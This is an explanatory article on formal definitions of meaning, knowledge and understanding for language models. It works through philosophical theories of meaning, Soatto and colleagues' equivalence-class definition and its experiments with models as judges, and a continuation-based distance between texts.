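# Formal definitions of meaning, knowledge and understanding for language models

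## What meaning, knowledge and understanding are, and what a formal definition must do

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, routinely say that the program understood a question or knew an answer. Critics deny it, and neither side usually says what would settle the matter. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) complained in *Taming AI Bots* that researchers seldom define "meaning" and "understanding" in a way that anyone can analyse or use in design. They offered a definition of their own, and other researchers have offered more. Some of these definitions adapt an old philosophical theory to trained models, and others start from the mathematics of the model.

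### How a language model assigns probabilities

GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, splits the word "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out. So a token need not carry any meaning of its own. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If $s(y)$ is the score of token $y$, then

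$$P(y \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{s(y)/T}}{\sum_z e^{s(z)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$, the temperature, is a setting that evens out the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

The same numbers give a probability for a whole text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, states the rule, which is the ordinary chain rule of probability:

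$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If each word in "The glass is half full" is one token, a language model computes the sentence's probability by multiplying the probability of "The" at the start by the probability of "glass" after "The", and so on up to "full" after "The glass is half". If "full" gets 0.6 at that last step and "empty" gets 0.3, the model assigns "The glass is half full" twice the probability of "The glass is half empty", because the earlier words are the same. These are probabilities of strings of words, so their ratio doesn't estimate how much water is in any glass.

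The scores come from training. In pre-training, developers start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), have the model predict each next token in a large body of text, and change the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over the actual next tokens, which measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. An actual next token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

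Fine-tuning is further training after that, on chosen examples or human judgements. Millière and Buckner describe the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, for instance by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers train a second model to give responses numerical scores that predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

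It matters whether a definition applies to a model after pre-training or after fine-tuning. Soatto and colleagues hold that a model fresh from pre-training contains no meanings, because it only predicts next tokens and a finished sentence has no next token. They think human judgements supply the meaning, and that these enter with fine-tuning. Schüle thinks fine-tuning mostly controls the output and leaves the model's internal representation of language largely unchanged, and cites earlier GPT models that showed similar abilities with meaning without this kind of fine-tuning. Both positions are defensible, but part of the disagreement is over what "meaning" is.

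### Three questions in one

The question "Does it understand?" can be about meaning, knowledge or understanding itself. Someone who hears that the moon's gravitational pull makes the tides rise and fall may grasp what the sentence means without knowing whether it is true. If they heard it from a reliable source, they may know that it is true but not understand how a pull from the moon could raise the sea. The philosophy of language deals with what sentences mean, and epistemology, the theory of knowledge, deals with what it takes to know or understand something.

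The English verb "understand" makes it easy to confuse understanding a language, which is largely a matter of meanings, with understanding something in the world, such as the tides. Schüle restricts "understanding" to the meanings of words and sentences, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) concentrates on understanding the natural world and other people. A model could do well at one kind of understanding and badly at the other.

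Meaning also raises two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* separates. One is what an expression means, and the other is what makes it mean that. The article compares them to an anthropologist's two tasks in studying table manners, listing a community's rules and explaining how those rules came to govern that community. The second question is harder for a language model, because the model might match a list of English meanings perfectly even if what gives the words those meanings depends entirely on the people who wrote the training text.

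### Four theories of meaning

The most established approach explains the meaning of a sentence through its truth conditions, which are what the world must be like for the sentence to be true. "Amelia sings" is true if and only if the person "Amelia" refers to is among the things that sing. Because the parts of a sentence determine its truth conditions, the approach explains how people understand sentences that are new to them. Its long-standing problem is that truth conditions can be too coarse to distinguish meanings. "Two and two make four" and "Every triangle has three sides" differ in meaning, but they have the same truth conditions because both are true in all circumstances.

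Inferential role theories reverse the order of explanation by using inference to explain meaning. Robert Brandom, their best-known defender, starts from the difference between good and bad inferences and treats the content of a sentence as what follows from it and what it follows from. On this view, nobody can understand just one sentence, because its content consists in its links to others.

Use theories, which go back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, explain an expression's meaning by the rules or regularities that govern how people use it. In Paul Horwich's descriptive version, "red" means red roughly because speakers tend to accept "that is red" when they have the kind of experience that a red surface normally produces. Brandom's version instead uses rules about when a community counts a use as correct.

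Causal theories extend Saul Kripke's idea about names. Someone introduces a name for a thing, other speakers pick it up and pass it on, and the name refers to whatever was named at the start of that chain. This works well for "Napoleon" but less well for "and". Even "water" raises a problem, because what the first speakers applied the word to was H2O, a liquid and a colourless liquid, and the theory needs a way to determine which of these the word refers to.

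These theories require a researcher to examine different kinds of evidence. Inferential links and patterns of use leave traces in text, so a model's probabilities are at least the right sort of evidence for them. Truth conditions relate sentences to the world, and a much-discussed thought experiment, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable, is about whether text alone could reveal them. No one could read causal history off a model's parameters, though records of the training data are relevant to it.

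### Two sentences about a glass

"The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" are a good test case for any definition of meaning, because people have reasons to say the two sentences mean the same thing and reasons to say their meanings differ.

Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, treats pairs like this one as logically equivalent: whenever one is true, so is the other. This assumes that "half" means exactly half, since a glass filled to the brim is at least half full but not half empty. Yet hearers draw different conclusions from the two descriptions. In an experiment by the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, participants read Mary's description of a glass whose contents had changed while she was out of the kitchen, then chose whether it had more likely been full or empty before. 50% chose full when Mary said "half full", and 80% did when she said "half empty".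 The gap was wider between "a quarter full" (35%) and "three quarters empty" (94%).

Fisher favours the explanation that speakers tend to pick the word for whatever has increased relative to some reference point, here the earlier state of the glass, and that hearers are sensitive to this habit. Fisher argues that the extra information belongs to what an utterance communicates, not to the sentence's standing meaning. One reason is that the puzzle was why equivalent sentences have different effects, and if the difference were part of their meanings, the sentences would not be equivalent. Another is that the information is only probable. Fisher grants that a broader notion of meaning could include it.

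So the pair has no single right answer, which makes it useful. A definition that counts the two sentences as the same behaves like a theory of truth conditions, while one that separates them captures something closer to use. A definition would be faulty, though, if it were presented as one kind but behaved like the other.

### Knowledge and understanding

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. To know something, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the belief must have an adequate basis, such as good evidence. Most epistemologists add that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge, but they disagree about how to rule out such cases. Researchers have applied five of the competing definitions to language models.

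A person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing next to nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. What people understand, by contrast, usually has parts that depend on one another. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Many philosophers therefore tie understanding to the ability to answer questions such as "what if things had been different?". Understanding also requires a person to grasp the right explanation, not merely hold it. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) takes grasping to be an ability to recognise instances of the properties that the explanation mentions. This may be why a teacher can tell a student a train's departure time in one sentence, but can explain diabetes for an hour without the student understanding it.

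Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone either knows that the train leaves at 4:15 or does not, but they can understand diabetes a little, fairly well or very well. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if they are sufficiently committed to the theory. How well they understand the subject then depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how far their commitment to it is justified. A formal definition that returns only yes or no misses these differences in degree.

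Some philosophers doubt that understanding and knowledge are so different. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge also takes abilities: to know that a traffic light is red, you must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". The sharpest dispute is over luck. Suppose your house burned down because of faulty wiring, every available source but one gives a plausible but false explanation, and you happen to consult the one that is right. Duncan Pritchard holds that you can then understand why the house burned down without knowing why. Other philosophers reply that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck undermines it just as much.

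This dispute matters in practice for language models because, if understanding is a kind of knowledge, it seems to require belief, and whether any AI system has beliefs is controversial. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping the account but replacing beliefs with representations that have similar causal or explanatory content.

### Constitution and evidence

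Claims about machine understanding often confuse evidence of understanding with what understanding is. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns the matching entry from a table of real observations. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. On one assessment, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly. EQUATION answers only 76% correctly because its formula ignores air friction.

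Two imaginary scientists disagree about which of the two programs understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. They could agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about what understanding is, so further scores on that assessment could not resolve their disagreement.

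Dr Decode holds a model-based account, which defines understanding by the internal representations a system has. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, which defines it by what the system can do. Chen and colleagues allow further requirements on either account, such as the right causal history or subjective experience, and turn the scheme into a five-step procedure for judging claims about a particular system. An ability-based account does not have to favour LOOK-UP, however. LOOK-UP's table lists only whole seconds, so it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres. Anyone who cares about performance on new cases can therefore rank EQUATION higher without examining how either program works.

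That reply does not cover a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, whose builders had written down in advance a good answer to anything a questioner might ask. No question is new to this machine, so testing it on new cases cannot expose it. A defender of an ability-based account must either accept that the machine understands or ask how it produces its answers, which is Dr Decode's question. Millière and Buckner treat the suspicion that language models are such machines as a hypothesis to refute with evidence. They argue that the models do more than retrieve stored answers, though the models sometimes reproduce their training text.

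Model-based accounts have their own difficulties. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, few people would say they understood the law. To count as understanding, the representation has to help the person apply the law correctly. Representations are also hard to identify. Researchers often infer what a model represents from its performance, which is the indirect evidence Dr Decode wanted to look past.

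### Four tests for a definition

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. A definition of meaning, knowledge or understanding for language models is an explication, and we can judge how good it is by asking four questions.

1. Can anyone compute or estimate it for a real model? The probability of one given sentence is easy to get. Anything that ranges over all sentences is not: for sequences of just ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000, a complete table of probabilities could need as many as $10^{50}$ separate numbers. A definition of that kind needs a method of sampling, and then the error of the sample is part of the answer.

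2. Does it match clear human judgements? "Catsup" and "ketchup" should come out the same in meaning, and "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" should come out different even though both are true. The word "clear" matters here. A definition does not fail because it takes a side on the half-full glass.

3. Does something trivial satisfy it? Suppose a definition says that two sentences have the same meaning when some rule sorts them into the same class. A rule that puts every sentence into one class satisfies that wording, and makes all sentences synonymous. Soatto and colleagues give a less extreme case, a rule that groups a sentence with its own syntactic transformations and so never gets beyond grammar. For understanding, the trivial case is a table that happens to contain the answers to the test.

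4. What theory does it express? Every formula for meaning or understanding takes a side in the disputes above, whether or not its inventors intended it, and it inherits the objections to that side. If it merges the two sentences about the glass, it has to deal with the complaint that truth conditions are too coarse. If it separates them, it owes some account of how much of what hearers infer belongs to the meaning of a sentence.

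## Meaning as a class of equivalent sentences

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a set of sentences. To decide which sentences belong together they use a discriminant, a function $\phi$ that maps a text to a list of numbers. A simple rule then sorts texts by the position of the largest number. Suppose $\phi$ returns three numbers, for food, money and weather. "Fry the onions until they are soft" might get (9, 1, 0), and "Bake the bread for an hour" might get (7, 2, 1). The largest number comes first in both lists, so the two sentences fall into the same class. In symbols,

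$$x \sim_\phi x' \iff \arg\max_k \phi(x)_k = \arg\max_k \phi(x')_k$$

where $\phi(x)_k$ is the $k$-th number in the list for $x$. Ties aside, every sentence lands in exactly one class, so this is an equivalence relation. Definition 1 then takes one line:

$$[x] = \{x' : x' \sim_\phi x\}$$

The meaning of a sentence is the class of all complete sentences that the discriminant sorts with it.

Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences. People express a meaning with one sentence and explain it with others, and since none of these has a special status, the relation between them defines the meaning. Mathematicians do something similar with fractions. The pairs 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are different, but none is the official one, so the fraction can be defined as the class of all such pairs.

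Under this definition, only complete sentences have meanings. A text that breaks off halfway has at most a provisional meaning, which you get by treating the text as if it ended there.

Definition 1 does not fix the discriminant $\phi$. "The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" belong to the same class if $\phi$ sorts sentences by how much water they report, but to different classes if it sorts them by whether the water has probably risen or fallen. Both discriminants are legitimate, so anyone deciding whether the two sentences have the same meaning has to defend a choice of $\phi$ first.

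### Meaningful sentences and well-trained models

Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are $10^{4000}$ strings of length 1,000, while Soatto and colleagues put the text on the internet at around $10^{10}$ tokens. Definition 2 is meant to exclude the gibberish. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the segments of sentences found on the internet, and $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$ everything that one can make by cutting, joining and completing them. A set of sentences $\mathcal{M}$ is meaningful if

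$$\mathcal{M} \subseteq \sigma(\mathcal{I})$$

A sentence can be meaningful in this sense even if it is false or silly. It only has to be one that a person could have written and posted, on the assumption that people mean something by the sentences they type.

Soatto and colleagues don't specify how long a segment is, except that it must be longer than one token, since otherwise every string would qualify. This gap matters because segments of two tokens would hardly be better. The pairs "of the", "the is" and "is of" all occur somewhere online, and you can chain such pairs into nonsense.

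Definition 3 concerns the model. Let $\mathcal{R}_\theta$ be the set of sentences that the model generates with probability $\theta$ or more. The model is well-trained if

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta \subseteq \sigma(\mathcal{I}) \quad \text{for some } \theta > 0$$

Soatto and colleagues describe this as a model that generates all meaningful sentences with high probability. But the formula only requires likely sentences to be meaningful, so a program that always writes "Yes." satisfies it. No model could satisfy the description in words, because the probabilities of different complete sentences sum to at most one, so at most $1/\theta$ of them can each have probability $\theta$ or more. If $\theta$ is one in a million, at most a million sentences can be that likely, but $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$ is infinite.

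The formula excludes almost nothing, because anyone can set $\theta$ above the probability of the model's most likely sentence. $\mathcal{R}_\theta$ is then empty, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, a program that emits random tokens counts as well-trained.

Claim 1, a few lines later in the same paper, is a much better condition. Under it, a model is well-trained if its next-token probabilities approximately match the real ones for any text likely to be on the internet. The "Yes." program fails this condition because "The glass is half" hardly ever continues with "Yes", and the random program fails it too. Replacing Definition 3 with Claim 1 would fix the definition with few drawbacks, but it would leave another of the paper's claims unsupported. Soatto and colleagues deny that a purely pre-trained model is well-trained, on the ground that it has never learned to represent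 meanings. Claim 1 gives no basis for this denial because it only requires matching internet text, which is what pre-training aims to do.

### Words as axes, meanings as regions

A language model's own output can serve as the discriminant. It consists of one score for each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary, so it places every text at a point in a $K$-dimensional space with one axis per token and straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Soatto and colleagues mean only this by Claim 2, which states that the embedding space of meanings is Euclidean and has words as its coordinate axes. They present the claim as an unremarkable consequence of their definitions.

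The meanings are regions of that space. Treating all the points in a class as one gives what mathematicians call a quotient space. Two meanings can't be added the way points can, because the class of the sum can depend on which points represent them. Suppose the space has two axes and points are classed by which coordinate is larger. Then (5, 1) and (2, 1) belong to the first class, and (0, 2) belongs to the second. Adding (0, 2) to (5, 1) gives (5, 3), which is in the first class, but adding it to (2, 1) gives (2, 3), which is in the second. Distance is also an unreliable guide to meaning, since (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are very close but differ in meaning.

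Postulate 1 describes how generation acts on these regions. Generation maps one text to another. Soatto and colleagues assume that this map is surjective on texts (every output comes from some input) but not injective (different inputs can lead to the same output). They postulate that the map is effectively a bijection, or one-to-one pairing, on meanings, so one can recover the meaning of the input from the meaning of the output with high probability. They call this the most fragile element of their analysis and say that testing it would require experiments that are not feasible today.

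Simple examples raise problems for the postulate that a model maps meanings one-to-one. "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" have different meanings, but both lead to "Four." One could reply that the model's state still contains the question after it has answered, so the two states differ. But this makes the postulate nearly trivial, since a question that is still in the state can of course be recovered. A coarse discriminant makes things worse. If the only meanings are "harmful" and "harmless", a one-to-one map has to send one kind of prompt to harmful replies. An assistant that answers both kinds harmlessly, as developers want, would therefore violate the postulate.

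### Does the meaning have to come from outside?

Soatto and colleagues hold that data never contain meaning and that something outside the data has to attribute it. For a photograph, the outside thing is the scene. A robot that takes part of an image for a chair can check by trying to sit on it. For text, it is the writer's brain, which nobody can inspect, so readers are left comparing sentences with other sentences. Human annotators therefore have to supply the discriminant, by scoring or ranking examples that a model then extends to new sentences. (Causal theories of reference look for the outside source in the history of the words instead.)

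Their conclusion that a pre-trained model contains no meanings rests on this argument and on the point that a finished sentence has no next token. But Definition 1 accepts any discriminant, so grouping complete sentences by the token a pre-trained model scores highest after each one gives equivalence classes, though these may be useless as meanings. Their conclusion needs the further premise that a discriminant counts only if people supplied it, which Definition 1 doesn't include.

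Soatto and colleagues' own footnote on the linguist J. R. Firth makes the premise harder to defend. Firth held that you know a word by the company it keeps. In the footnote, they extend Definition 1 to words, take $\phi$ to be how often each word occurs near others, and get a formal version of Firth's idea. This extension works without an annotator, because the counts come from text alone. The writers of the text could be counted as the outside source, since they chose which words to put together. That would imply that meaning is present in pre-trained models too, because pre-training learns from the same choices.

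There is also a mathematical result on the side of pre-training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that a model trained only to predict the next token already contains a score for whole answers. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Treat each token as an action and the training text as the expert's behaviour, and one standard version of that problem has the same objective as next-token prediction. The model's token scores therefore already solve it. Li and colleagues turn them into a reward for each token, and when they add up the rewards over a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate terms cancel:

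$$r(y) = \alpha \log P(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt.

Two answers to the same prompt share $V(x)$, so ranking them by this reward is the same as ranking them by probability. Whether that ranking agrees with what people value depends on the training text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the proof assumes the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations, which text from the internet often is not. Li and colleagues also bound how far the model's preferences can stray from the expert's by $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the model's log-probability for a token and the expert's. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so with $\alpha = 1$ and an answer of 100 tokens, the bound is informative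 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02.

Still, Li and colleagues found that the reward beat the usual practice of prompting a model to act as judge, and that it could surpass judges trained on human preferences. They drew it from base models, which they define as either pre-trained models or ones with supervised fine-tuning. So the claim that a pre-trained model contains no meaning is too strong, at least if a score for whole sentences is enough for meaning. The weaker claim that next-token training doesn't guarantee that the score follows human judgement still holds. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) uses no judge and instead extracts meanings from a pre-trained model's possible continuations.

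### Tarski and falsifiability

Soatto and colleagues say their definition is consistent with at least some theories of meaning in epistemology. Besides Firth, they mention the logician Alfred Tarski, whose best-known example is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They consider this self-referential because, unless something external connects the quoted sentence with its meaning, the second half is only another sentence in a different font.

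That misreads the example. The first half names a sentence, and the second half uses the same words to talk about snow. They do have a point, since somebody who knew no English would learn nothing from it, but Tarski was defining truth and took the meanings of the words for granted. Definition 1 is also further from Tarski than their discussion suggests, because truth plays no part in it. If the annotators sort "Snow is white" with "Grass is green", the two sentences have the same meaning by this definition, whether or not either is true.

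A use theory matches this definition more closely. In Brandom's version, a community's standards determine which uses are correct, much as a group of annotators here determines which sentences count as equivalent.

They are half right that a robot's guess about a chair is falsifiable while an attribution of meaning to a text is not. A text file alone can't test what the text means, but a file of images alone can't test the robot's guess either. The robot has to test it in the world, for example by trying to sit on the chair. A reader of "There is a chair in the kitchen" can also go and look, and a linguist can take the chair away and see whether speakers still accept the sentence. The hypothesis that speakers treat two sentences as equivalent makes a prediction that the speakers can refute.

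### Language models as judges

In 2023 Soatto and colleagues tested whether language models could attribute meaning to complete sentences. They gave a model a conversation and two replies, and asked which reply was better by some standard, such as being less harmful. Each prompt contained two worked examples, and they repeated the runs with 20 random draws of those examples. They scored the model by the percentage of cases in which it chose the reply that people had preferred.

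They used six datasets of human preferences: Helpful and Harmless from the AI company Anthropic, WebGPT Comparisons, and three question-and-answer categories from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the table below, "constant answer" is the score for always giving the same label, and "trained judge" is the best public model that developers had trained for the purpose. LLaMA-7B has only been pre-trained. Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Vicuna-13B is a larger fine-tuned model.

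| Dataset | Constant answer | Trained judge | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50.3 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Harmless | 51.7 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| WebGPT | 57.3 | 76.7 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 64.1 |
| askphysics | 53.5 | 78.1 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 57.5 |
| askengineers | 53.0 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| explainlikeimfive | 53.8 | 71.5 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

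Soatto and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models cannot capture meanings and that fine-tuned ones can. The results for the older pre-trained models fit the first claim. GPT-2-XL scored the same as the constant answer on five of the six datasets, so it was probably giving the same answer every time. LLaMA-7B fits less well. Its accuracy was no better than chance on Harmless, but on Helpful it was halfway between chance and the trained judge's accuracy, without any fine-tuning.

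The second half, that meaning enters through fine-tuning, is weaker still. If it were true, one would expect fine-tuning to add more than two points, but averaged over the six datasets, LLaMA-7B scored 57.6 and its fine-tuned version Alpaca-7B scored 59.6. Fine-tuning lowered the score on Helpful. Vicuna-13B, with nearly twice as many parameters, averaged 58.0, while the trained judges averaged 73.0.

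The most impressive scores came from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. It scored 75.0 on Helpful, against 75.5 for the trained judge on the same examples, and 78.6 on WebGPT, against the judge's 76.7. Soatto and colleagues list it as a model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and take its scores as a sign that developers could do without a separate judge. OpenAI's index of its own models gives a different history. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which refers readers to that index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against such a judge, itself trained on human comparisons. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was text-davinci-002. A comment under the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* summarises the index in the same way. Confusion about the two models was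 common at the time, and the post itself corrects the opposite mistake, the belief that text-davinci-002 had gone through reinforcement learning.

So the GPT-3 result can't show what a model does without reinforcement learning. The result was also uneven, with the model scoring 51.1 on explainlikeimfive, below the score from always giving the same answer. Soatto and colleagues used at most 200 examples on four of the datasets to save money, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. They found that putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the model's Harmless score from 60.5 to 64.5, but that is only eight more correct answers out of 200.

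A bigger problem is that the experiments measure which answers people prefer, not whether people think the answers mean the same thing. People can prefer one answer about magnetism to another because it is clearer, kinder or more accurate. A model could sort paraphrases perfectly and still fail this test. A better experiment would have asked people which sentences mean the same thing and checked whether the model grouped them the same way.

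### Judges that disagree

The scores also depended heavily on which worked examples the prompt contained. Both pre-trained and fine-tuned models performed well with some examples and worse than random with others. This is awkward for Definition 1, because if the model is the discriminant, the prompt is part of the discriminant, and a sentence's meaning can change when the examples do. Soatto and colleagues correctly point out that one good prompt is enough, but finding out which prompt is good requires comparing its results with human labels.

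The labels also conflict. Soatto and colleagues measured how evenly people's votes split between the two replies, in bits of entropy, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. The averages in four categories of the Stanford data ranged from 0.77 (explainlikeimfive) to 0.85 (askengineers). A three-to-one split gives 0.81, so in a typical case about a quarter of the voters disagreed with the rest. Soatto and colleagues compare the labels to axioms, because no consistent system of meanings can follow from inconsistent axioms. If half of the annotators call a sentence toxic and the other half don't, there is no right answer for a discriminant to learn from their votes.

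Careful annotation wouldn't remove the problem, because people can apply different standards without making mistakes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the Helpful and Harmless data, judges trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to rank replies the opposite way. Both kinds of judge are discriminants learned from human judgement, and Definition 1 gives no reason to choose between them.

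### Too few meanings or too many

Even if the annotators agree and the judge sorts sentences perfectly into harmful and harmless, the whole language has only two meanings. A recipe for onion soup and a tip about deducting travel costs are both harmless, so they would count as having the same meaning. This is almost as coarse as the trivial rule that puts every sentence into one class.

One way to make the classes finer is to use more judges and count two sentences as having the same meaning only if every judge sorts them alike. Twenty yes-or-no judges can distinguish up to $2^{20}$ classes, about a million, and only a few are needed to separate sentences about soup from sentences about taxes. But adding a judge can only split classes, never merge them. If one judge checks spelling, "Pass the catsup" no longer means the same as "Pass the ketchup". Someone still has to decide which differences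 matter to meaning, and that decision is most of what a theory of meaning was supposed to provide.

A discriminant that required identical internal states would give every sentence its own meaning. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost surely leave a model of the standard design in different internal states after the last token. "Almost surely" means that the probability of a coincidence is zero when the starting parameters are chosen at random, and ordinary training doesn't change that. They also compared 100,000 texts with one another, making about five billion comparisons for each model, and found no two texts with the same state. A useful discriminant therefore has to ignore some differences between internal states.

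Counting two sentences as equivalent when their lists of numbers are similar enough would ignore small differences, but this relation need not be transitive. For example, if three sentences are represented by arrows at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, two could count as equivalent when the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.8. The first then matches the second and the second matches the third, since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, but the first doesn't match the third, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Without transitivity there are no equivalence classes and, on Definition 1, no meanings. Treating all sentences linked by a chain of matches as equivalent would restore transitivity, but a long enough chain could join "The soup is cold" to "The soup is boiling".

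*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) compares texts by the next-token probabilities that a model gives them. If texts are related whenever their probabilities are similar, the relation is reflexive and symmetric but may not be transitive. Dividing the possible probabilities into fixed classes, and relating texts whose probabilities fall in the same class, produces true equivalence classes. Soatto and colleagues handle overlapping labels in a similar way, treating each combination of labels as its own class, so that "food and money" is separate from both "food" and "money". The drawback is that the boundaries between classes are sharp, so nearly identical sentences can fall into different classes.

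*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups sampled answers by meaning, reports that its test is not strictly transitive and so does not guarantee a unique set of classes. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Inspection of the groups in that paper showed that the equivalences were usually clear-cut. This is reassuring for short answers to the same question, but less so for a definition that has to cover every possible sentence.

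### From classes to distributions over classes

Soatto and colleagues concede much of this at the end. They write that people disagree about which sentences are equivalent, so the definition must use probability distributions over equivalence classes instead of the classes themselves, but they do not develop the idea.

If the classes are fixed and the annotators disagree only about where a sentence belongs, the proposal defines the sentence's meaning as the distribution of their labels. A sentence that 70% of them call toxic and 30% call tame has the meaning (0.7, 0.3). This keeps the disagreement that a majority vote would discard, but an ambiguous sentence and a clear one that people judge by different standards can get the same distribution. Two sentences will seldom have exactly the same distribution, so equivalence again requires a threshold for how close they must be.

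Disagreement about "half full" and "half empty" goes deeper. Somebody who thinks that the two sentences mean the same and somebody who doesn't are dividing up the language differently, so the distribution has to range over ways of dividing it. One can then ask what share of annotators put two given sentences into the same class, and write that share as $p(x, y)$. Each annotator's own classes are transitive, which leads to a simple inequality:

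$$p(x, z) \geq p(x, y) + p(y, z) - 1$$

If 90% of annotators equate the first sentence with the second, and 90% equate the second with the third, then at least 80% equate the first with the third. If both figures are 60%, the guaranteed minimum is only 20%. Sameness of meaning is therefore a matter of degree, and in a chain of near-synonyms, the guaranteed agreement between the first and last sentences falls with each link, as it should. For "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty", the degree of equivalence is the percentage of people who equate them, which anyone can estimate by asking enough people. What this percentage measures depends on the question people were asked, and none of the six datasets asked whether two sentences mean the same thing.

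## Meaning as the distribution of possible continuations

A pre-trained model can be used to measure how close two sentences are in meaning without anyone labelling them. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues define the meaning of a text, for a given model, as the scores that the model gives to everything that could follow it. Under this definition, "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" and "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" are close in meaning because much the same text could follow either, whereas different text would follow "A dog is barking at a fly".

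If a continuation $t$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, its score after the text $s$ is

$$M(t \mid s) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s\, a_1 \dots a_{i-1}) \right)^{1/m}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It equals one divided by the perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a continuation of two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.45, the product is 0.09 and the score is its square root, 0.3. Taking the root keeps long continuations from scoring low just for being long, but the scores no longer sum to one, so "distribution" is a slightly loose word for them.

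The next token alone is not enough to tell meanings apart, because "The" is likely after almost any sentence. Longer continuations distinguish the sum from the question about a horse's legs. Both have the answer "Four", but a remark about hooves is much more likely to follow the horse question.

### A distance between two texts

To compare the texts $u$ and $v$, Liu and colleagues use

$$d(u, v) = \mathbb{E}_t \, \bigl| \log M(t \mid u) - \log M(t \mid v) \bigr|$$

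where half of the continuations $t$ come from $u$ and half from $v$. Nobody can average over all possible continuations, so they sample. The model writes 20 continuations of each text, up to 20 tokens long, then scores all 40 after both texts. The distance is the average absolute difference between the log scores.

Here is the calculation for the two sentences about the glass, with invented numbers. Suppose only three continuations are possible and each is a single token, so its score is its probability.

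| Continuation | After "half full" | After "half empty" | Share of draws | Difference in log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheers!" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| "Refill?" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| "Careful!" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

Weighting each difference by its share of draws gives a distance of about 0.64. If "The glass is 50% full" gave the same continuations probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3, its distance from "half full" would be 0.10. With 40 draws, the standard error of the 0.64 estimate would be about 0.07, small enough to tell the two cases apart.

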